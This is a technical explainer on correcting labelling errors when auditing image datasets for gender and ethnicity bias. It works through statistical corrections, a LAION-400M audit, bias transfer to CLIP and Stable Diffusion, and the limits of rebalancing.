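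This is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold. The conditions were favourable, because the pictures were all faces and the error rates came from similar pictures. For CLIP, Teo and colleagues measured the error rates on portraits of real celebrities. They corrected only the overall share of women, whereas correcting a co-occurrence count would require error rates for people with and without each object.

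### Misclassification matrices

When the software can mislabel both the identity and the object, the analyst can put the error rates in a misclassification matrix. Each row is a true combination, such as "woman with a bicycle", and each column is a combination the software reports. Each cell gives the probability that the software reports the column's combination when the row's combination is true. With two genders and one object, which is either present or absent, the matrix has four rows and four columns.

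Multiplying the true counts by these probabilities gives the expected observed counts, so the analyst can solve the equations for the true counts. In the bicycle example, the software labels 90% of the women with bicycles correctly and labels the other 10% as men. It reports 450 women with bicycles, so the true number is 450 / 0.9 = 500. The other 50 women are among the 550 reported men with bicycles, which leaves 500 men and a corrected ratio of 1.

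A smaller matrix for gender alone would not correct the false ratio in the bicycle example. Averaged over all pictures, the classifier labels 0.5% of women as men. Correcting with that figure restores the totals of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, but it spreads the 50 mislabelled women across pictures with and without bicycles, so the ratio stays at 1.21. The gender matrix works for the vehicle example, where the errors are unrelated to the object, and recovers the true rates of 30% and 10%.

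Even the larger matrix applies the same error rates to every woman with a bicycle, but errors can be concentrated in a subgroup. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) examined women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared their new surname. Software that guesses race from surnames classified only 10.9% of the Hispanic women in this group correctly, compared with 50.6% when it used their previous surnames. An average error rate for all Hispanic women would be badly wrong for this group. The same could be true of women cycling in helmets if most women in the validation sample have no helmet.

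People the classifier can't label need their own column. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of using language models to infer demographics from names, warns that dropping such people creates a selection bias that a single matrix can't remove. If the validation sample includes them, the analyst can measure how often each true combination is labelled "unclear".

The four-by-four matrix has 12 error rates to estimate, because the four cells in each row must add up to 1. Each true combination needs at least a hundred or so hand-labelled pictures, which will be hard to find for rare combinations. Analysts who want to control for other variables, such as the type of scene, can correct a regression for labelling errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested four ways of doing this. In their simulations, only their own method, which adds a model of the errors to the regression, could handle systematic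 errors in both the outcome and the explanatory variables.

#### Probabilities instead of labels

Some classifiers return a probability for each group, so the analyst can count someone with a 70% probability of being a man as 0.7 of a man and 0.3 of a woman. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter to the most likely race, they overestimated the white share by 5.8 percentage points. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated it by 1.4 points.

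The weighted method is less reliable for measuring gaps between groups. In the mortgage data, it underestimated the racial gaps that hard labels had exaggerated. It also requires accurate probabilities, and a commercial service's confidence scores may not be accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far require the analyst to estimate every relevant error rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the total error directly, using a random sample of the dataset's own pictures:

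corrected rate = machine's rate in all pictures + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

The human and machine labels are each 1 if a laptop was found in the picture and 0 if not. Suppose people check 1,000 random pictures of women and find laptops in 200, while the service found them in 90. The correction adds 11 percentage points to the women's rate, raising it from 9% to 20%. For men it adds 8 points, raising the rate from 12% to 20%. The 95% interval for the corrected ratio is about 0.88 to 1.14. The human labels alone would give 0.84 to 1.19, so the machine labels add some precision.

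Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes no assumption about the kinds of errors the vision service makes, but it requires correct human labels and a sample that represents the whole dataset. Mozer (2026) argues in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that PPI is algebraically the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. Mozer also discusses how subgroup estimates are affected when prediction errors differ between groups. Because errors can differ in this way, a comparison of men and women needs a separate correction for each.

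To correct the identity labels as well, the analyst can treat "perceived woman with a bicycle" as a single feature that people and software each mark as present or absent. The analyst can then correct the share of pictures in each of the four combinations and calculate the ratio from the corrected shares.

The same 1,000 pictures per group would give an interval of about 0.83 to 1.21 with the Rogan-Gladen formula, even if the analyst already knew there were no false labels. That formula is more useful when the analyst wants to apply known error rates to several similar datasets, because PPI needs new hand labels for each one.

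### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) uses the same idea but gives every picture its own corrected value, so the analyst can use the results in a regression. It also works when some pictures had a higher chance of selection than others. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, set out the standard version:

1. Use the hand-labelled pictures to train a model that predicts the human label from the machine's label and anything else known about the picture.
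2. For pictures without a human label, use the prediction.
3. For pictures with one, use the prediction + (human label − prediction) / (probability of selection).

If the prediction is 0.1 and the probability of selection is 5%, a picture that people check and find to contain a laptop gets 0.1 + 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.1. Among similar pictures that contain a laptop, 19 in 20 are not checked and get 0.1, and one gets 18.1, so the average is exactly 1. Poor predictions make the result less precise without biasing it.

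The analyst must know every picture's probability of selection, and none can be zero, so a sample of pictures that "looked interesting" won't work. The model in the first step should make predictions only for pictures it wasn't trained on.

Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, applied DSL to three image studies, on perceived violence at protests, pictures shared on Twitter by the Black Lives Matter movement, and news coverage of immigrant caravans in the United States. They found that ignoring even the small errors of highly accurate systems can cause substantial bias.

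### When the human labels share the bias

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Suppose people find 90% of the laptops in men's pictures but only 80% of those in women's, and the service never finds one that they missed. PPI and DSL would then give rates of 18% and 16%. So would Rogan-Gladen, because the analyst would overestimate the service's recall, putting it at 67% for men and 56% for women. A matrix built from these labels would have the same fault. The false ratio would fall only from 1.33 to 1.13, and the confidence interval wouldn't account for the remaining error.

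Adding more annotators won't help if they make the same mistakes. Chew and Williams instead have an expert review some of the human labels, and use those reviews to correct the rest before applying DSL. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the ordinary labels contained useful information. The expert has to review some cases where the annotators agreed as well as those where they disagreed, because two annotators can miss the same laptop.

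The expert can usually tell whether an object label is correct by looking carefully, but for perceived gender the analyst first has to decide what counts as correct. Suppose most viewers of a full picture would take someone in a garage to be a man, but viewers shown only a crop of the person would see a woman. "Man" may be the right label for a study of how the whole picture comes across, but it would be wrong for a study of whether people seen as women in crops appear in garages. Chew and Williams define the truth in such cases as whatever the chosen review procedure would decide, so the analyst needs to choose that procedure before collecting labels.

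### How many pictures a rare object needs

The analyst needs about 170 pictures containing the object in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recall like the one for laptops (60% and 45%). If the object appears in 20% of pictures, a random sample of 850 per group will supply them, but if it appears in 0.1%, the sample has to be 170,000 per group. Schwemmer and colleagues cite a study in which one person took nearly 35 hours to code 1,818 images. At that pace, coding both samples of 170,000 would take about 6,500 hours, although a yes-or-no question about one object would be quicker.

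Machine labels save little manual labelling when the object is rare. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) calculated how many labels a study would need to detect a one-point change in how common melanoma is in a set of 33,126 skin images, 1.8% of which show it. The study would need 1,334 labels without machine predictions and 1,296 with the best of three models. In a study of two common types of cell, good predictions reduced the number from 785 to 306.

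False labels also do more damage to rare objects. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if 0.1% of items belong to a category, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Measuring such a low rate directly requires checking a huge number of negatives. The analyst can avoid this by checking a few hundred of the reported objects to estimate precision, and then using:

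true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

Recall is still difficult to estimate, because the missed objects could be in any of the pictures the service didn't label with that object. A second service or a lower confidence threshold can narrow the search. Suppose 1,000 of a million women's pictures show a unicycle, and the service detects 500 of them. Lowering the threshold adds another 5,000 pictures, including 450 of the missed unicycles. Checking a random 2,000 of these pictures would find about 180 unicycles, which gives a good estimate of the 450.

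That leaves 994,500 pictures with 50 unicycles among them. If the analyst checks 2,000 of these pictures and finds no unicycles, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1,500 unicycles, and the service's recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 53%. Finding none in 30,000 would lower the limit to about 100 and narrow the range for recall to 48–53%. The analyst would then have to repeat the work for men.

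For most rare objects, it makes more sense to combine them into a broader category or to calculate how large the errors would have to be to explain the result. If there are few false labels and the identity labels are accurate, the true ratio of men's to women's rates is the observed ratio multiplied by women's recall and divided by men's. Missed objects could fully explain an observed ratio of 2 only if the service's recall for women were half its recall for men. With the recall from the laptop example, 45% for women and 60% for men, the true ratio would still be 1.5.

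## Auditing a web-scale dataset with open models, and what trained models learn from it

An analyst who cannot inspect a commercial service can instead use open models, which anyone can download and run. Girrbach and colleagues used several such models to label the people in LAION-400M. They then tested whether the gender patterns they found also appear in models trained on this kind of data.

### Labelling 200 million people

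LAION distributes web addresses, not pictures, and pictures disappear from the web over time. The copy that Girrbach and colleagues collected in September 2022 has 376 million pictures with their captions, 90.7% of the original. They labelled the people in four steps:

1. YOLO11, an open object detector, found about 277 million people (an appendix gives 267 million).
2. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 200 million people in 108 million pictures. To choose this limit, they shrank hand-labelled crops from PHASE until open models no longer matched the human gender labels reliably.
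3. Three multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, each judged a sample of 3 million boxes. The possible answers were male, female, both, and unclear.
4. They took 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, 25,000 for each answer, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. That classifier then labelled all 200 million people.

For about a quarter of the "both" examples, only two of the three models agreed, because that answer was rare.

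They used seven groups for perceived race or ethnicity. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and kept a person only if all three models chose the group that the search term suggested. All three did so for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Person boxes, in 200 pictures | 82.5% of pictures correct; 10% had a box around something else; 7.5% missed someone |
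| Gender classifier, on held-out boxes labelled by the models | 97.2% accurate |
| Gender classifier, on PHASE | 95% |
| Gender classifier, on FACET | 90% |
| Race or ethnicity classifier, on held-out boxes labelled by the models | About 87% |

The 97.2% is the least informative of the gender figures because its test set comes almost entirely from the easier cases, the 73% of the 3 million boxes for which all three models gave the same answer. The 95% on PHASE is more informative because people supplied the labels.

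The gender labels (42% men and 35% women) leave about 23% of people as mixed or unclear. The classifier for race or ethnicity marked more than half of people as unclear and labeled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group. In tests, the classifier wrongly marked White people as unclear more often than people in other groups, so their true share may be higher.

Girrbach and colleagues point out that only 17% of the pictures show both men and women, and because a caption describes the whole picture, a model has many chances to link words with one gender.

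### Words in captions

Girrbach and colleagues looked for harmful associations by finding every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. They compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset, leaving out pictures with mixed or unclear groups.

| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
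| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

These are relative changes. If men appeared in half of the pictures that show one gender, a 57% increase would put them in about 79% of those with a crime word. The 206% increase means the share of Middle Eastern people roughly tripled, from a small base.

The counts measure how often people appear in pictures whose captions contain certain words. The pictures themselves were not checked for weapons or prison cells. A caption containing "arrest" or "prosecution" could accompany a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. The list also includes "battery", which could match an advertisement for camera batteries. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what the pictures show, but better evidence about what a model could learn, because a model trained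 on LAION-400M receives the same pairs of pictures and captions.

The race figures have another weakness. The classifier learned the Middle Eastern group from pictures whose captions mention countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of these may be news photographs. If it learned to rely on signs of a news photograph, such as microphones or uniforms, it would apply that label too often to the kind of picture whose caption mentions crime. Girrbach and colleagues tried to balance the search terms within each group, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

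Whether pictures of men or women have more hostile captions depends on the measure. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% were negative for men's pictures, compared with 21% for women's. But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to the captions of women's pictures. Many of its highest scores were for sexual content, and its training data focused on hatred of women and immigrants.

Another of their analyses comes closer to counting objects. An open model, InternVL3-8B, described each of the 200 million people and their surroundings. The researchers sorted the descriptions into topics and used PMI to find the topics most associated with each combination of gender and ethnicity. Middle Eastern men were associated with firearms and the military, Southeast Asian women with markets and fruit, and White women with pregnancy and flowers. The method also linked Southeast Asian people with the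 programming language Java, because it used that topic for the Indonesian island of the same name. As with the trains in Know Your Data, someone had to read the results to notice the mistake.

### Open models compared with a commercial service

| | Open models | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone can examine the model files, though often not the training data | Customers see only the responses |
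| Repeatability | The same files can label the pictures again years later | The company can replace the model |
| Cost | Computing time and staff | About $402,000 for image labels on 400 million pictures |
| Validation | Analysts can test and replace each step | Analysts can test only the final labels |
| Objects | 80 categories with YOLO11, or free descriptions | Thousands of words |

Girrbach and colleagues released their code, bounding boxes and descriptions, but they share the gender and ethnicity labels only on request and under terms of use. This protects the people in the pictures but makes the audit a little harder to check. Repeating the audit from scratch would be even harder, because more of the pictures will have disappeared since 2022.

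Open models give an analyst more control, but running them takes technical skill. YOLO11, which Girrbach and colleagues used only to find people, can also detect the other 79 kinds of object in COCO, including bicycles and ovens. It seems a better choice than a commercial service for auditing those objects, provided that the analyst checks its recall for each group. Commercial services are still useful for rarer objects because they have larger vocabularies.

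### Whether agreement removes a shared bias

Requiring three models to agree removes most errors that the models make independently. Suppose each mislabels 10% of people. If the errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about only 1 person in 1,000. But if all three treat short hair as a sign of a man, they could be wrong about the same 10%, and requiring agreement would remove none of those errors.

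Girrbach and colleagues chose models with different language components and training data to make shared errors less likely. But models can still learn the same stereotype from different collections of web pictures. In the 2026 study of faceless figures, for example, the four open models shared a bias against female representations.

Comparing the labels with human judgements is a better test. Two people labelled 648 of the pictures, and the classifier never labelled someone a man when they chose woman, or the reverse. It sometimes assigned a gender where they chose "unclear", using clothing or other context when most of the person was hidden.

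Finding no confusion between men and women in 648 pictures is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. In the earlier bicycle example, mislabeling 0.25% of people was enough to create a false association. An analyst would need a larger check, focused on the objects in the audit, to rule out a false association like that.

On FACET, the classifier disagreed with 10% of the human gender labels, and the other open models the researchers tried disagreed with 10–13%. After looking at some of the disputed pictures, the researchers concluded that about 10% of FACET's labels are probably wrong. They may be right, but a bias shared by the models would produce the same pattern. New annotators who saw neither set of labels could help settle the question.

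For race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.64 and 0.65). This suggests the classifier reproduces human perception reasonably well, including its inconsistency. People often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, so the exact figure of 206% is less reliable than its direction.

The written descriptions may contain a bias of their own. Crime words appeared in only 0.1–0.3% of them, but nearly three times as often for men as for women, and twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for White people. Girrbach and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether this comes from the pictures or the model, and conclude from the low rates that the model's effect is not pronounced. The low rates mean that few descriptions are affected, but an audit of associations compares groups, and a nearly threefold difference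 between groups is large even when the words are rare.

### Testing whether the bias transfers

To see whether models learn these patterns, Girrbach and colleagues used words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". Their main list had 2,261 words that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the pictures that showed only men or only women and calculated what share showed women.

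They then measured the same word's gender bias in versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Using CLIP's similarity scores between words and pictures, they calculated:

bias = (average similarity to women's pictures − average similarity to men's pictures) / standard deviation of all the similarities

For Stable Diffusion, they asked for 100 pictures of each category and calculated the share showing women. The two versions they tested were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that they expected to be similar.

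A straight line fitted to the dataset's figures explained 57–71% of the variance in CLIP's bias, depending on which pictures represented men and women. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M itself. For Stable Diffusion, it explained about 64%. More flexible curves added only one to three percentage points. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

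This is strong evidence that counts in the data can predict which words a model will associate with women or men. The 64% measures how well the dataset's differences between words match the model's, not how much of Stable Diffusion's bias the data caused. If a model doubled every word's lean towards men or women, the line would explain 100% of the variance, although half of the model's bias would come from exaggerating the data.

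A good fit also doesn't show that LAION caused Stable Diffusion's bias. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a part of OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data isn't public. That part may have learned similar stereotypes from other web pages, so the bias could match LAION's without coming entirely from it. Shared labelling errors could also improve the fit, because InternVL3-2B, one of the three models used to train the gender classifier, also labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

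The relationship was much weaker for crime words. Nearly all of the 59 tested leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned in the data poorly predicted how strongly it leaned in CLIP. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. It may also be because almost all of the words lean the same way, which leaves less variation to fit a line to.

This test counted words in captions, which is its main limitation for an audit that uses a labelling service to detect objects in images. A bicycle in the background may have less effect on a model if the caption doesn't mention it. It is still unknown whether counts of detected objects predict a model's bias as well as counts of caption words do.

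### When a model's bias exceeds the dataset's

A model amplifies a bias if its output is more skewed than its training data. Zhao and colleagues reported an early example using imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with activities and the people doing them. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the trained model named a man as the cook in only 16% of the new pictures it labelled as cooking. On average, the skew grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities in imSitu and 3.6 points for objects in COCO.

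They reduced the effect by adjusting the model's predictions so that the gender ratio for each activity or object stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method only aims to match the training data, so even a perfect correction would leave men as only a third of the cooks.

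Whether an image generator amplifies a bias depends on which training pictures the researcher compares with its output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. In this first comparison, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between men and women than the training pictures were.

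However, the prompts were short and never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions did. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" is therefore most like the captions that don't mention gender, and those mostly accompany pictures of men.

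| Comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last row makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions specify a gender. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the model only with captions that had no gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. They also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the generated pictures. This may hide an important kind of bias, since Girrbach and colleagues found many words that mostly accompany women in the data but produce mostly men in Stable Diffusion.

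Seshadri and colleagues argue convincingly that most of the apparent amplification comes from the difference between captions and prompts. This finding is useful to a developer, because rewriting captions might help more than changing the model, but it matters less to someone who types "engineer" and gets pictures that are 10% women when women make up 25% of the engineers in the training data.

Changing the settings used to generate a picture can also raise or lower the bias of the same trained model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found this in *How I Met Your Bias* by varying the settings of the sampler, the procedure that turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. Counts from the training data can't predict this effect, because the data and the model stay the same.

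### Gender signals throughout the picture

Removing one association leaves many others for a model to learn. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* by training classifiers to tell pictures of men from pictures of women after removing most of the content. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random picture of a woman as more likely to show a woman than a random picture of a man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

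| What the classifier received | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% | 63% |
| Only a list of the objects present | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Only the size and position of the person's box | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Only the picture's average colour | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Average colour probably works because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera and have lighter skin. In COCO, a classifier that used only the presence or absence of ten randomly chosen objects also reached 58.0%.

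Meister and colleagues report that women fill 18% of the picture in COCO's training set and men 13%. *REVISE* reported the opposite, with 14% for women and 27% for men. Relying on either result would be unwise until someone explains the difference.

They conclude that removing every sign of gender is largely infeasible, because recognising objects requires some of the same information. They don't claim that all of these signals are harmful or that every model will use them. An AUC of 58% is only slightly better than guessing, so colour alone reveals little about any one picture. But many weak signals together can preserve an association even after a developer has balanced the most obvious pair.

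### Rebalancing and filtering

The simplest way to rebalance a dataset is to remove pictures until each object appears equally often with men and women. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) did this for every object in COCO. They then trained a program to guess a person's gender from a list of objects, taken either from the correct labels or from the predictions of a model trained on the data. A score of 50% would mean the list gave no information about gender.

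| Training data | Pictures | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification | Model accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 53.8 |
| Balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 42.9 |

Here amplification means how much more the predictions reveal than correct labels would with enough random errors added to make them equally inaccurate. Balancing didn't reduce it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, if children often appear in cooking pictures, and appear more often with women than with men, a model could use a child as evidence of cooking and so predict cooking more often for women.

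The title is fair, but balancing helped somewhat. Predictions from the model trained on the balanced data revealed less about gender overall (63.2% instead of 70.5%), though some of that drop may have come from the model's lower accuracy. However, balancing 79 kinds of object removed nearly three-quarters of the pictures.

A later, much larger test was more encouraging. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion pictures with text. They trained some on the original data and others on data in which they had balanced men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. These changes took out only about 10% of the examples.

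Balancing the training data reduced two kinds of bias. The first, a tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures with no evidence of gender, depended mainly on the data used last in training, so a final stage on balanced data was enough to reduce it. The second, the association between gender and occupations, changed only gradually with the time spent on balanced data, so a developer can't expect a short final stage to do as much to weaken a stereotype about pilots, for example.

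The researchers changed the data and retrained the models, so their results are better evidence of cause than the linear fit for LAION-400M. They also tried removing the correlation between gender and related objects such as computers and briefcases, in case a model linked pilots with men through machines in the cockpit. This reduced the first kind of bias but left the association with occupations worse than simpler balancing did, probably because the software couldn't meet all the requirements at once.

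After balancing, the models tended to classify pictures better but were worse at matching pictures with captions, although better data and a newer model design seemed to prevent that loss. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to make a model behave fairly when people use it.

A developer who has flagged a few pairs, such as women with ovens, can therefore expect rebalancing to weaken those associations but not remove them. A sensible test before changing the full dataset would be to train two small models, one on the original data and one on the balanced data, and compare their output. For the crime words, rewriting misleading captions may be better than deleting pictures, because deletion would leave even fewer pictures of groups that are already rare in the dataset.

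Rebalancing can also make a dataset worse if the labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the service found the bicycle in 90 of 100 men's pictures but only 60 of 100 women's. A developer who deletes 30 of the men's pictures to make the reported numbers equal will leave 70 men and 100 women with bicycles. The developer needs to check the service's recall for each group before deleting anything.
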